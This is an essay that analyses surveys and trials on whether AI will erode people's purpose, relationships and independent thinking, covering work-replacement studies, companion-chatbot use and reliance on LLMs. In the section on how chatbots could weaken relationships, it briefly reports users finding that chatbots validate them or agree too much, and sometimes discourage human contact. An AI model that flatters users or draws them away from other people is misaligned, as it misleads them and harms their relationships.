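Even the workers who most valued the job itself would usually leave it for less than their salary. The median intrinsic worker would leave for 80% of current pay, compared with 70% for the median transactional worker. For someone earning $60,000, that is $48,000 rather than $42,000. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and other differences, the average gap was about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for the nearly one in four intrinsic workers who refused every offer.

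These results weaken the second premise. If work were most people's main source of purpose and they had no good substitute, few would give it up for less money than they already earn. But many respondents may have imagined leaving a job for something else worthwhile, such as caring for grandchildren or starting a band. They would also be leaving by choice, while their work was still needed. The answers show that many people would give up their present job, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would cope if no one needed their work.

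Google DeepMind's support for the research matters because the company builds AI systems and has an interest in how people see the loss of jobs. The conclusion doesn't obviously favor the company, though. Jacobs argues that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers but could fail to compensate them for the other things they get from work.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's October survey asked U.S. adults nationwide about the future of work, and asked workers how important their own work was. Among workers, 81% called paid work extremely or very important to their role in their family, and 70% said it was that important to their sense of meaning and purpose. About 60% of U.S. adults have a job, so the 70% amounts to roughly 42% of all adults. The question didn't make workers compare their jobs with anything else, so a father could call his job very important to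 his sense of purpose even if his children were far more important to it.

People mention family more often than work when asked what makes life meaningful. In a 2021 Pew survey that put this as an open-ended question in 17 advanced economies, a median of 38% mentioned family and 25% mentioned occupation. RethinkX, a think tank optimistic about automation, uses this kind of ranking to argue that most people's meaning doesn't depend on a paycheck. The ranking only partly supports that argument, because a job can also be how someone provides for the family they mentioned.

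The 65% of adults who agreed that people will lose purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful could do so without expecting AI to have that effect. But another question in the October survey covered something close to that condition, and 62% said they expect most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. At least 27% of adults (65 + 62 − 100) and at most 62% gave both answers. The share of Americans who expect AI to damage purpose through worse jobs is somewhere in that range, and their fear is different from the fear of having no job.

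People tend to prefer a society with guaranteed jobs to one with guaranteed income. In a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% guaranteed income (TIME, 2026). The survey averaged fewer than 20 people per country, so it can't show what any one nation thinks. But Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* also found that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income.

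In what appears to be the same global survey, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* found that people who preferred jobs often gave purpose, identity and social connection as reasons. Others worried about crime and drugs in a society without work. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research center at the University of Cambridge, told TIME that people prefer jobs because they trust their ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to pay them a stable income. People may therefore choose guaranteed jobs for financial reasons as well as for purpose.

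Wanting to leave your own job on full pay is consistent with fearing a society where nobody has a job. Someone who quits alone still has neighbors who work, and she can look for another job if she gets bored.

Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, reviewed the research and concluded that the relationship between work and meaning is much less clear than people commonly suppose. It varies greatly among workers today and has varied over history. That fits Jacobs's results, in which one worker in five won't leave for any amount offered and most would accept a pay cut to stop working. The second premise is true of many people, but an average hides how much people differ.

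### Whether anything else would be enough

Retirement is the most common way to stop working without becoming poor, so it is a natural test of the third premise, but the results are mixed. Paul and his colleagues found that retirees lacked the latent functions almost as much as unemployed people did, though they were less short of money. Students' access to these functions was closer to that of employed people, and the shortfall for homemakers was not statistically significant.

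Jahoda's theory implies that retirees, too, should have less purpose, and simple comparisons find that they do. But age and poor health can both push people into retirement and reduce their sense of purpose. To account for this, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, used the ages at which Americans become eligible for Social Security. Many people retire at those ages because benefits become available, not because their purpose has changed. In data on 8,113 adults, they found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose considerably. The gains came mainly from people of lower socioeconomic status who had left jobs they didn't like.

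This is the best evidence against the third premise, since it shows that many people find more purpose after leaving work than they had in it. But it comes from people in their sixties who had already had careers and whose friends were in the same position. A 25-year-old with no prospect of work would have to fill perhaps 60 years. Retirees also spend much of their time on things that are useful to others, such as minding grandchildren or running a food bank, and if the first premise is read literally, AI would take over many of those tasks too.

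Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* takes as its main case 18th-century aristocrats, one of a few groups in history who lived whole lives without needing to work. They didn't work for pay or regard work as a source of meaning, and those at court spent their lives largely on relationships and social position. Their example shows that people can have ambitions without a career. But their rank depended on most people being below them, and some had real duties such as governing. Neither the rank nor the duties would carry over easily to a society in which everyone had as much leisure as they did.

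Many people find it hard to imagine purpose apart from work. When Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* asked nearly 1,000 voters how people should earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work, many suggested skilled trades or jobs based on care and human connection. Only some questioned whether earned income should be the basis of purpose. Because the question also asked about earning a living, it would have steered people toward jobs.

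In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need and concluded that people would spend their lives playing games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." In golf, for example, the easiest way to get the ball into the hole would be to carry it there, but players accept rules against this because the rules make the activity possible. By this definition, a man who builds his own house when a machine could produce one instantly is playing a game, with an aim he can fail to achieve.

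Suits also gave the strongest objection. At the end of the book, his main character imagines the people of utopia realizing that everything they do is a game. Many of them decide that their lives are worthless, because they can't bear not doing anything useful. One reply is that useful work must eventually serve something people value for its own sake. People build hospitals so that patients can go home and do things they enjoy, and if those things had no value, the hospitals wouldn't have much either. This reply shows that a life of games could be worth living, but people used to being useful might still not feel that it was.

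Chess is a small real-world test. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet people still devote years to improving at the game. The test is limited, though, because few of them depend on chess for all their purpose, and a player who wins a tournament can still impress other people.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of most jobs, which he thinks are bad for people and getting worse. He worries that AI will also take over activities such as science and solving moral problems. People would then enjoy the results without having helped to achieve them, which he thinks would weaken an important source of meaning. His preferred answer, close to Suits's, is a society in which people pursue skill, friendship and achievement in games and other invented settings. That answer works better for purpose than for mattering, because a player's achievements don't need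 to affect anything outside the game.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes between a world where machines do all the jobs and one where they also remove the reason for most leisure activities. There would be little reason to exercise if a pill kept you fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge in your head. Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves artificial goals, and that other people could give them reasons to act. If your friend wants a song you wrote, a better song by a machine won't do. Traditions and promises can work the same way, since it partly matters who keeps them.

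Susskind is more concerned with what a government should do in the meantime. If work matters only for the income, the government can pay people a basic income, but if work is a source of meaning that nothing else can replace, the government has a reason to guarantee jobs. Either policy relies on a view of what makes a life meaningful, and he notes that this is awkward for liberal states, which try to stay neutral on such questions.

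### A person with full pay and nothing useful to do

Losing a job, losing an income and no longer being needed usually happen together, but a thought experiment can separate them. In it, a machine has replaced Maria, a 40-year-old physical therapist, and does her job better than she did. She receives her full salary for life. Everyone else is in the same position, and machines can do every useful task better than people can.

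When she loses the job, she also loses a schedule, daily contact with colleagues, and goals that somebody else sets. She could rebuild much of this by joining a choir that rehearses every morning and performs every month. Since all her neighbors are out of work too, she probably feels little shame. Her income hasn't changed, so she avoids the financial strain that causes much of the harm in real unemployment.

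Being useful is the hardest thing to replace. Suppose a woman volunteers at a clinic where patients recover faster when a machine treats them. Every hour she spends treating them leaves them slightly worse off than if the machine had done it. She could keep practicing her skills as a hobby, but she couldn't honestly believe that anyone's recovery depended on her. She might still have her aims but no longer feel that she mattered.

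Real cases differ from hers in at least one important way:

| Person | Income | Useful to others | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off worker | Mostly lost | Less than before | Lower well-being, partly from lost money |
| Retiree with a pension | Mostly kept | Often, to family or as a volunteer | Fewer latent functions, but purpose can rise |
| Homemaker | Often shared with a partner | Yes | No statistically significant shortfall in latent functions |
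| Maria | Kept in full | Not for any task that a machine can do | None, since nobody has lived this way |

The cases of the homemaker and the retiree suggest that people can do reasonably well without a job as long as they have enough money and somebody needs them. Neither case can show what would happen to Maria. The replacement argument is therefore stronger for people whom no one needs than for people who only lose their jobs.

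But Maria may not be in that position. Her son may want her at his soccer game, and a machine that watched more attentively and took better photographs would be no substitute. Her mother may want Maria herself to visit. If the value of these things depends on who does them, a machine can't do them better, and Maria is still needed. The replacement argument would then fully apply to her only if her son and mother came to prefer the machine's company.

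## The expected weakening of human bonds

People who lose their jobs can still be needed if their family and friends want their company, so the fear about purpose depends partly on how AI affects relationships. Rainie and Anderson found that 69% of American adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people, the largest majority for any fear in the survey. Of all adults, 33% expected "a lot" of weakening and 36% expected "somewhat", so slightly more than half of the worried majority expect only a moderate change.

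### What the question covered

Worries about AI and human company mix together four things that can change separately:

- **Contact:** how often people see or talk to each other.
- **Relationships:** how close people are, how far they trust each other and what they would do for each other.
- **Loneliness:** the painful feeling of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants.
- **Attachment to a chatbot:** a tie to a product, which a person can form with or without close friends.

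A retired bus driver who starts talking to a chatbot every evening may feel less lonely and grow fond of the chatbot. He may also phone his brother less often while the two of them stay as close as ever.

The 69% figure concerns relationships. Some respondents probably also had contact or loneliness in mind, since people who expect others to meet less often may call that a weaker bond. But the figure doesn't measure how many people expect more loneliness or whether anyone's own friendships have suffered.

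Other pollsters have found somewhat less pessimism with a narrower question. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, 5% expected it to improve that ability and a quarter expected no difference. Most of the remaining fifth weren't sure. Without that fifth, the pessimists were 50 out of 80, or about 63%, much closer to the Center's figure. In October 2025 SSRS and the Project Liberty Institute found 56% on a similar question, according to a newsletter by the polling firm Edison Research (2025).

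"Bonds" covers more than the ability to form relationships. AI could also weaken an existing relationship, such as a 40-year marriage. This difference in meaning, along with fewer unsure answers, may explain most of the gap between 50% and 69%. Worry may also have grown in the eleven months between the surveys, but the questions are too different to tell by how much.

Young adults, who use chatbots most, were the most pessimistic in both earlier polls. In the Pew poll, 58% of people under 30 expected relationships to get worse, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over.

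In its January 2025 survey of LLM users, the Center put a related question to a random half of respondents, and 63% of those 239 people thought social isolation was a likely result of AI. The margin of error for a group that small is about 7 points, so the rise to 69% in 2026 could be chance. The questions also differed, since the 2025 one was about isolation and went only to LLM users, while the 2026 one was about bonds and went to all adults.

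### Who counts as a companion user

Four days after the main survey began, the Center started another survey about people who use chatbots socially. YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users for Rainie and Husser on May 18–22, 2026. It narrowed them to a sample of 4,031 that resembled the population in gender, age, race and education, of whom 1,000 qualified as "AI companion users". After weighting, these users made up 27% of adults who use the internet. Results for the 1,000 have a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

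To qualify, someone had to have used an LLM in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Multiplying each share by 0.27 gives a rough figure for all adult internet users:

| Purpose | Share of companion users | Share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement or entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on their minds | 32% | 9% |
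| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplaying situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Entertainment, the most common purpose, is also the least social. Someone who once asked Gemini for a limerick counts as a companion user. The largest share for any other purpose is 38%, so at most 62% of the group could have qualified through entertainment alone. The true figure is surely lower, since different people chose different purposes. But among the 8% of companion users who open a chatbot only a few times a year, the shares for the other six purposes add up to 56%, so at least 44% of them qualified through entertainment alone.

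The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) announced that 27% of adult internet users have "significant emotional or social interactions" with LLMs. That description fits only some of the people the survey counted, such as those who confide in a chatbot.

The broad definition is also why Pew's figures look so much lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. In the same February survey, about half of adults used chatbots at all, so the shares among users are 20% and 8%. Pew asked separately about fun or entertainment, and 25% of adults said yes. If Pew had combined all three uses into one category, its total would have been at least 25% and possibly well above the Center's 27%.

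The surveys found similar rates for comparable uses. About 5% of internet users in the Center's survey turned to AI when lonely, while 4% of adults in Pew's used it for companionship. Between 10% and 19% of the Center's respondents used AI for personal advice or to discuss feelings, depending on how many did both, compared with 10% of Pew's who used it for emotional support or advice. The Center's wording was broader, since advice on "life choices" could include choosing between two apartments. The Center's figures could also be slightly higher because YouGov relies on people who sign up for surveys and because AI use had grown for three more months.

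Question wording also affected the finding about friendship. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users directly whether they consider AI a friend, 31% said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated. When another question in the same survey offered three descriptions of the relationship, 45% called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator, 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and only 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. So between 5% and 8% of adult internet users have something they would call a friendship with a chatbot, and many of them seem to use the word loosely.

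### How chatbots could weaken relationships

The simplest way is by taking up time. How much this matters depends on what people would have done otherwise:

time lost with people = time spent with the chatbot × share of that time they would have spent with people

Someone who chats with an AI for 30 minutes a day, and would have spent a fifth of that time talking to friends, loses 6 minutes of company a day. If the chatbot only replaces television, they lose none. The companion survey gives some reason to think that AI often replaces little time with friends. In that survey, 39% had talked to AI when bored or while doing something else, such as driving or cooking, when many would otherwise have been listening to the radio. The survey also found that 59% would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, 27% value both about equally, and 11%, or about 3% of adult internet users, prefer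 AI.

For human bonds, advice may matter more than time. When someone asks her sister how to handle a quarrel at work, the sister learns what is going on in her life and sees that her own judgment is valued. If she asks a chatbot instead, the advice may be as good or better, but her sister doesn't hear about the quarrel. In the companion survey, 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 29% had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships. One respondent wrote of crying to a chatbot "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family". This may spare her husband some trouble, but it also deprives him of a chance to be useful to her, which is part of mattering.

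Not all of these conversations replace human ones. Rainie and Husser found that 39% of companion users have told AI things they would not tell other people. If they would never have told anyone, the chatbot did not take a friend's place. But people sometimes tell somebody when a secret becomes unbearable. One respondent described severe mental health problems to a chatbot while hiding them from family and from a therapist. The chatbot may have comforted the respondent, but it may also have made it easier to keep hiding the problems from people who could help.

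A chatbot also gets only one side of a quarrel. Among companion users, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said it sometimes agrees with them too much. A woman who repeatedly argues with her boyfriend wrote that she discusses this with ChatGPT and never with her friends, and that it validates her feelings with reasoning. A friend who knows the couple might tell her when her boyfriend has a point.

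The hardest effect to test is a loss of patience with people. One respondent praised AI as "endlessly patient and always polite". No spouse or colleague is always like that, so people who get used to AI may find ordinary company more tiring and put less effort into it. In the survey, a fifth of companion users said AI is at times more reliable than their friends or family, and 6% said it at times discourages them from talking with other people. These results are only indirectly relevant, and neither shows that anyone has become less tolerant. To test that, researchers would have to measure how people treat each other before and after months of chatbot use.

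Chatbots are also easy company because users don't have to give anything in return. One respondent saw this as the main difference from friendship, writing, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." A person who receives plenty of support from a chatbot could still miss giving support to others.

### How chatbots could strengthen them

Rainie and Anderson found that 24% of LLM users, or roughly 16% of adults, have used an LLM to roleplay a personal encounter in advance. A man who dreads asking his brother to share the care of their mother can try out the conversation, notice that his opening sounds like an accusation, and change it. This helps only if he then calls his brother. If the rehearsal relieves his frustration enough that he never calls, it has helped him avoid his brother. The survey doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

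Half of companion users (51%) found AI very or moderately helpful for handling social situations. In the written answers, some respondents described using it to get along better with people. An autistic respondent uses AI to interpret conversations and plan replies, and a grandparent had asked a chatbot how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson.

Isolated people have the least to lose from time spent with a chatbot, because little of that time would have gone to anyone else. One respondent, kept at home by poor health, relies on AI for social needs. Use seems to be more common among people with little company. Rainie and Husser sorted companion users by how sociable they were, and 29% of the least sociable used AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. Whether AI helps them in the long run depends on what else is available. Someone who can't leave the house may have no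 better option, but a shy student in a dormitory might otherwise have met his neighbors.

In Pew's survey, 72% of chatbot users said that using chatbots neither helps nor hurts their relationships with other people, while 13% said it helps and 15% said it hurts. Users in Rainie and Anderson's survey were more positive about their social skills, with 18% saying AI had improved them and 9% saying it had worsened them. The difference isn't surprising, since a person can become better at handling conversations without becoming closer to anyone. Both results are self-reports, though, and people may overlook a gradual change or blame it on something else, such as their job.

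### Trials of chatbot use and loneliness

Unlike a survey, a randomized trial can show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots. It assigns treatments at random, so any later difference between the groups should come from the treatment or from chance.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of roughly 110 people.

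Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did socializing with real people. Both coefficients were 0.02, which is tiny whether the unit is questionnaire points or standard deviations. Emotional dependence on the chatbot rose by 0.10 and problematic use by 0.04. These changes were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but with hundreds of participants even a very small change can be significant.

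As in the bus driver's case, participants became a little less lonely, socialized a little less and grew more attached to the chatbot. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so randomization can't show that ChatGPT caused any of these changes. The researchers mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes. People could socialize less in a month when many finish visiting relatives, whether or not they use AI.

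The researchers randomly assigned participants a type of chatbot and a type of conversation. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. Voice initially seemed better than text for both loneliness and dependence, but its advantage shrank among heavy users. A chatbot's design can therefore make some difference to its users, but these results don't show whether they would have been better off without one.

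A smaller trial did include people who used no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships. A lack of effort doesn't explain the results, since both groups kept to the routine on about 6.6 days a week.

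The researchers did find a difference in the desire to connect with other people. The chatbot group scored higher after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not on the first day or the last. The result is shaky because the researchers compared five outcomes, some of them several times, and each extra comparison makes a chance difference more likely. It is also ambiguous, since talking to a chatbot may have made people want company, which would be good for their friendships, or may have left them feeling that something was missing.

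The absence of other effects is weaker evidence than it sounds. With two equal groups of n people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

With 91 people in each group, this comes to 0.42, slightly more than the 0.38 by which factory closures lowered well-being on average. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect on loneliness as large as the effect of job loss on well-being. It makes a dramatic change within three weeks unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

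Earlier research had looked more encouraging. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than before, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. Participants also underestimated how much talking to the chatbot would help. However, the relief after each session shrank over the week.

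These findings are compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an hour without changing how lonely he is in general. The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. It may do more for loneliness than no activity and about as much as a word game, but nobody in these trials spent the ten minutes phoning a friend. Researchers most need a comparison with such calls if AI weakens relationships by replacing them.

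### Heavy use

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is probably the most alarming result in the research, but it is a correlation. The researchers set a minimum of five minutes, and participants chose how much longer to stay. Someone who had just gone through a breakup might have talked to ChatGPT for an hour a night because he was already lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this problem but can't account for a breakup in the second week.

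The companion survey has the same limitation. Among companion users, 29% of those who use chatbots daily turn to them when lonely, compared with 11% of those who use them a few times a year. Also, 29% of daily users describe AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante, compared with about 10% of less frequent users. Heavy use may cause attachment, attachment may cause heavy use, or something else, such as living alone, may cause both.

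To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as ten minutes or an hour a day, or pay some heavy users to stop for a month. Until they do, the claim that heavy use damages relationships is plausible but unproven. Any such damage would also affect a minority. Only 36% of companion users, about 10% of adult internet users, use a chatbot every day, and many of them have it write emails or explain the news.

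The public's forecast also concerns a longer period and a larger change than any of these trials covered. The trials lasted a month at most and used chatbots from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more absorbing. They also measured only the people who used the chatbots, not their friends and relatives. If a woman stopped asking her sister for advice, a trial might record that she was as content as before, but it would not measure how the loss of contact affected her sister.

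## Independent thinking and dependence on chatbots

A woman who takes a quarrel at work to a chatbot instead of her sister loses some contact with her sister, and she may also stop working the quarrel out for herself. When Rainie and Anderson asked adults how confident they were that other people will keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, 55% were not confident and 15% were confident.

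### Reliance and dependence

The Center uses "agency" to cover both forming a judgment and acting on it. Critical thinking is part of forming a judgment, and means weighing the reasons and evidence for a claim before accepting it. People rely on a chatbot when they let it do work or make a judgment that they would otherwise do themselves or get from someone else. They depend on it when they can no longer manage without it, or no longer really decide when to use it.

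Frequency of use doesn't distinguish sensible reliance on a chatbot from dependence, since both can involve daily use. A shop owner who can't read Portuguese might have Gemini translate a supplier's email, then check the price and delivery date against the figures in the original. Her reliance is sensible because she never knew Portuguese, so she loses no skill, and she checks the parts where a mistake would cost her money. A trainee insurance adjuster who pastes every claim into ChatGPT and forwards its verdict is becoming dependent. After a year of this, he couldn't assess a claim if the system went down, and he wouldn't have noticed a wrong verdict in the meantime.

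His dependence also differs from the emotional dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial. He may feel nothing at all for ChatGPT.

A simple formula shows when relying on a chatbot makes someone more accurate:

accuracy with the chatbot = a + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the chance that the chatbot is right, and c is the share of its mistakes that the user catches and corrects. Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of some kind of question right. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, she gets 95% right if she catches half of its mistakes. If she catches none, she gets 90% right, which is still better than working alone. With a chatbot that is right half the time, she gets only 50% right if she accepts every answer. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that she never overrules a correct answer.

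For the trainee, c depends on what he can do himself, so the less he practices, the fewer mistakes he catches. This is also why losing some skills matters more than losing others. Few people miss doing long division, because calculators almost never get it wrong. Losing the ability to judge an insurance claim is worse if the machine's judgment still needs checking.

### Doubt about other people's thinking

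On a related question, 50% of adults were not confident that most people will use AI appropriately and effectively, and 15% were confident. The other 35% were in between or gave no answer, compared with 30% on critical thinking. The confident share was also 15% for both critical thinking and motivation and purpose. This match suggests that many respondents were expressing a general attitude to AI and people rather than judging each ability separately.

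As with purpose, being "not confident" that people will keep an ability is weaker than expecting them to lose it. Someone who sees a 60% chance that people will go on thinking critically could still honestly say that he isn't confident. The question was also about whether people will *retain* the ability, which implies that they have it now. Someone who thinks most people have always believed whatever they read could answer "not confident" without blaming AI.

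The item on use also has a problem, because someone can use a chatbot "effectively" without using it "appropriately." For example, a student might get Claude to write an excellent essay for a class that forbids it.

Later accounts left out much of this. Sanchez reported that 55% of respondents "worried about" people's ability to think critically. But worry is a feeling, and the man with the 60% figure may not be worried about the other 40%.

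On the survey's web page, the Center's Rainie and Anderson go further, writing that nearly two-thirds of adults said AI is "likely to seriously diminish" people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. Only the figure for purpose, 64%, is close to two-thirds. Their figure for both agency and thinking is 55%, which they list under human agency although the question was about critical thinking. Neither question asked whether the harm would be serious.

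Between 19% (64 + 55 − 100) and 55% of adults must have both chosen the pessimistic statement about purpose and lacked confidence in people's thinking. The summary's figure is therefore at least about ten points too high, and the error could be much larger.

An earlier survey gives better evidence of what people actually expect. In its July 2025 questions about how AI would change 12 human capacities by 2035, the Imagining the Digital Future Center defined individual agency as "the ability to act independently in the world", which is the acting half of agency without the judging half. Four of the answers bear on independent thinking:

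| Capacity | More negative change | More positive change | Fairly equal | Little or no change | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agency | 49% | 11% | 23% | 6% | 12% |
| Willingness and capacity to think deeply | 53% | 14% | 16% | 5% | 12% |
| Thinking analytically about thinking | 53% | 10% | 19% | 5% | 13% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 16% | 22% | 4% | 10% |

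About half of the respondents (53%) expected more harm than good for deep thinking, even though they could choose a middle answer. Ten months later, a similar share (55%) lacked confidence in critical thinking. The surveys used different questions, so the similarity proves little, but it makes it more likely that most of the 55% actually expect some loss. The fear about thinking seems stronger than the fear about purpose, where only 42% expected mostly negative change.

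The survey shows less clearly how large a loss they expect. On another question, 52% expected considerable or dramatic change in human capacities and behavior overall, but the question didn't cover whether the change would be good or bad. Elon University noted in its news release that the public was considerably more negative about decision-making and people's ability to think about their own thinking than the experts the Center had canvassed.

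Other polls found the same worry. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic. More than half feared that AI would make people lose the ability to think for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. College teachers were more pessimistic. The Elon News Network, Elon's student news organization, reported that 95% of more than 1,000 faculty members surveyed in November 2025 feared that AI would increase students' overreliance on it. Large majorities thought it would diminish critical thinking, though 61% also thought it could enhance learning. Teachers read students' work, so they have more evidence than most adults, but they mostly notice the students who use AI badly.

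### What users admit about themselves

The survey asked LLM users about their own experience, so their answers don't depend on guesses about other people or the future. Of these users, 51% had felt lazy or felt they were taking easy shortcuts, 39% had felt they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, 39% had felt as if they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated.

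The Imagining the Digital Future Center had asked LLM users about the same four feelings in January 2025. People could answer "a lot of times", "sometimes", "not very often" or "no". The published totals count "not very often" as a yes, which matters when comparing the two surveys. Rainie and Anderson describe the 51% as people who felt lazy "at least some of the time", which seems to exclude that group.

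If "at least some of the time" excludes "not very often", the 2025 figure to compare for laziness is 26%, not 50%, and the share has nearly doubled. The share who felt too dependent would have risen from 16% to 39%, which seems very unlikely. All four 2026 figures are within six points of the 2025 totals that include "not very often", and two are within one point. The 2026 totals almost certainly include those answers too, and "at least some of the time" loosely means "ever".

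| Feeling while using an LLM | January 2025 | Of which "not very often" | May 2026 | Change | Change needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, or taking too easy a shortcut | 50% | 24 points | 51% | +1 | 8.2 |
| Becoming too dependent | 33% | 17 points | 39% | +6 | 7.4 |
| As if cheating | 35% | 18 points | 39% | +4 | 7.9 |
| Manipulated | 21% | 10 points | 22% | +1 | 6.7 |

In 2025, about half of the people who reported each feeling said it didn't happen very often. Only 9% had felt lazy "a lot of times", and 4% had felt too dependent that often. If the answers split the same way in 2026, about a fifth of users feel too dependent more than rarely.

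The increase in dependence is the largest of the four, but it could still be chance. In 2025 the Center put this question to only 261 people, with a design effect of 1.33. Applying the 1.37 from the full January 2025 sample to the 2026 survey gives

margin in 2025 = 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 261) × √1.33 = 6.6 points

margin in 2026 = 1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,163) × √1.37 = 3.3 points

margin of the difference = √(6.6² + 3.3²) = 7.4 points

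The 6-point increase is smaller than the 7.4-point margin of error for the change, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 13. If nothing had changed, two samples like these would differ by 6 points or more about one time in nine. The uncertainty is greater if the Center again gave the question to only half of its users.

The rise in all four shares is weaker evidence of change than four independent increases would be, because the same 239 people answered the 2025 questions about laziness, cheating and manipulation. If that group happened to be a little less self-critical than users in general, all three 2025 figures would be too low.

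The 2026 respondents were also probably all weekly users, whereas the 2025 survey included occasional users, who have far fewer chances to feel lazy. So among people who use chatbots equally often, these feelings may not have become more common, and may even have become rarer as the novelty wore off.

The share of all adults who feel too dependent on LLMs has almost certainly grown, though, mainly because more people use them. In January 2025, 52% of adults used LLMs and 33% of those users felt too dependent, or about 17% of all adults. In May 2026, 65% used them and 39% of users felt too dependent, or about 25% of all adults. Chance would rarely produce an 8-point increase, since the margin of error for the change is between 4 and 5 points.

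These feelings differ from dependence. A sensible shortcut can feel lazy, and whether something is cheating depends on the rules, which differ between a classroom and an office. In January 2025, 10% of users said they relied on LLMs "a lot" for things that were important to them. So at least roughly 23% of users felt that they were becoming too dependent without relying on LLMs a lot. Some were probably uneasy about small things, such as no longer writing their own birthday messages. Conversely, the trainee adjuster might report no dependence because he has never had to work without ChatGPT.

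People also tend to judge themselves leniently. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) surveyed undergraduates at Dartmouth College and across the United States, along with graduating high school seniors. The students reported much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. In a representative sample, both reports can't be accurate, since each student is also somebody else's peer. Students either underreport their own misuse or overestimate their peers', and most likely do both. Still, 92% agreed that using AI is harmful to writing.

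### Checking answers and following advice

Users also described habits that should protect them. Two-thirds (66%) said they check the accuracy of AI answers against sources other than LLMs, and 46% compare answers from several models. About half (51%) have completely given up on a particular chatbot because they found it performed badly.

At the same time, 73% of users follow AI recommendations always, most of the time or sometimes. At least 39% (66 + 73 − 100) both follow recommendations and check them against other sources, and somebody who follows advice after checking it relies on a chatbot in the way the shop owner does. The group to worry about is those who follow the advice without checking it. The published figures put this group between 7% and 34% of users, a range too wide to be reassuring or alarming.

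Neither figure measures how often people did these things or how much was at stake. Someone who once looked up a date on Wikipedia could say they cross-check, and someone who cooked a dinner that Gemini suggested has followed a recommendation. People also tend to give the respectable answer, so the 66% who say they check is probably too high, and the 39% who say they feel too dependent may be too low.

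Comparing models is a weaker check than it looks, because their mistakes can come from the same source. If two chatbots each get one answer in ten wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But if both learned the same error from the same web pages, their answers will agree, and the user will be more confident in something false.

Checking doesn't catch everything. In January 2025, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision because they relied on wrong information while using an LLM, although more than half of them said this hadn't happened very often. Another 9% didn't know. The 23% figure is also based on 261 people, and it includes only mistakes that users noticed.

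### Experiments on judgment

Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* describes experiments in which people solving problems could consult an AI. Researchers made the AI wrong half the time to test whether people would notice its mistakes. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting the AI's answer without thinking the problem through. They attribute this to people treating fluent answers as authoritative, and so not feeling the slight doubt that would normally make them stop and think.

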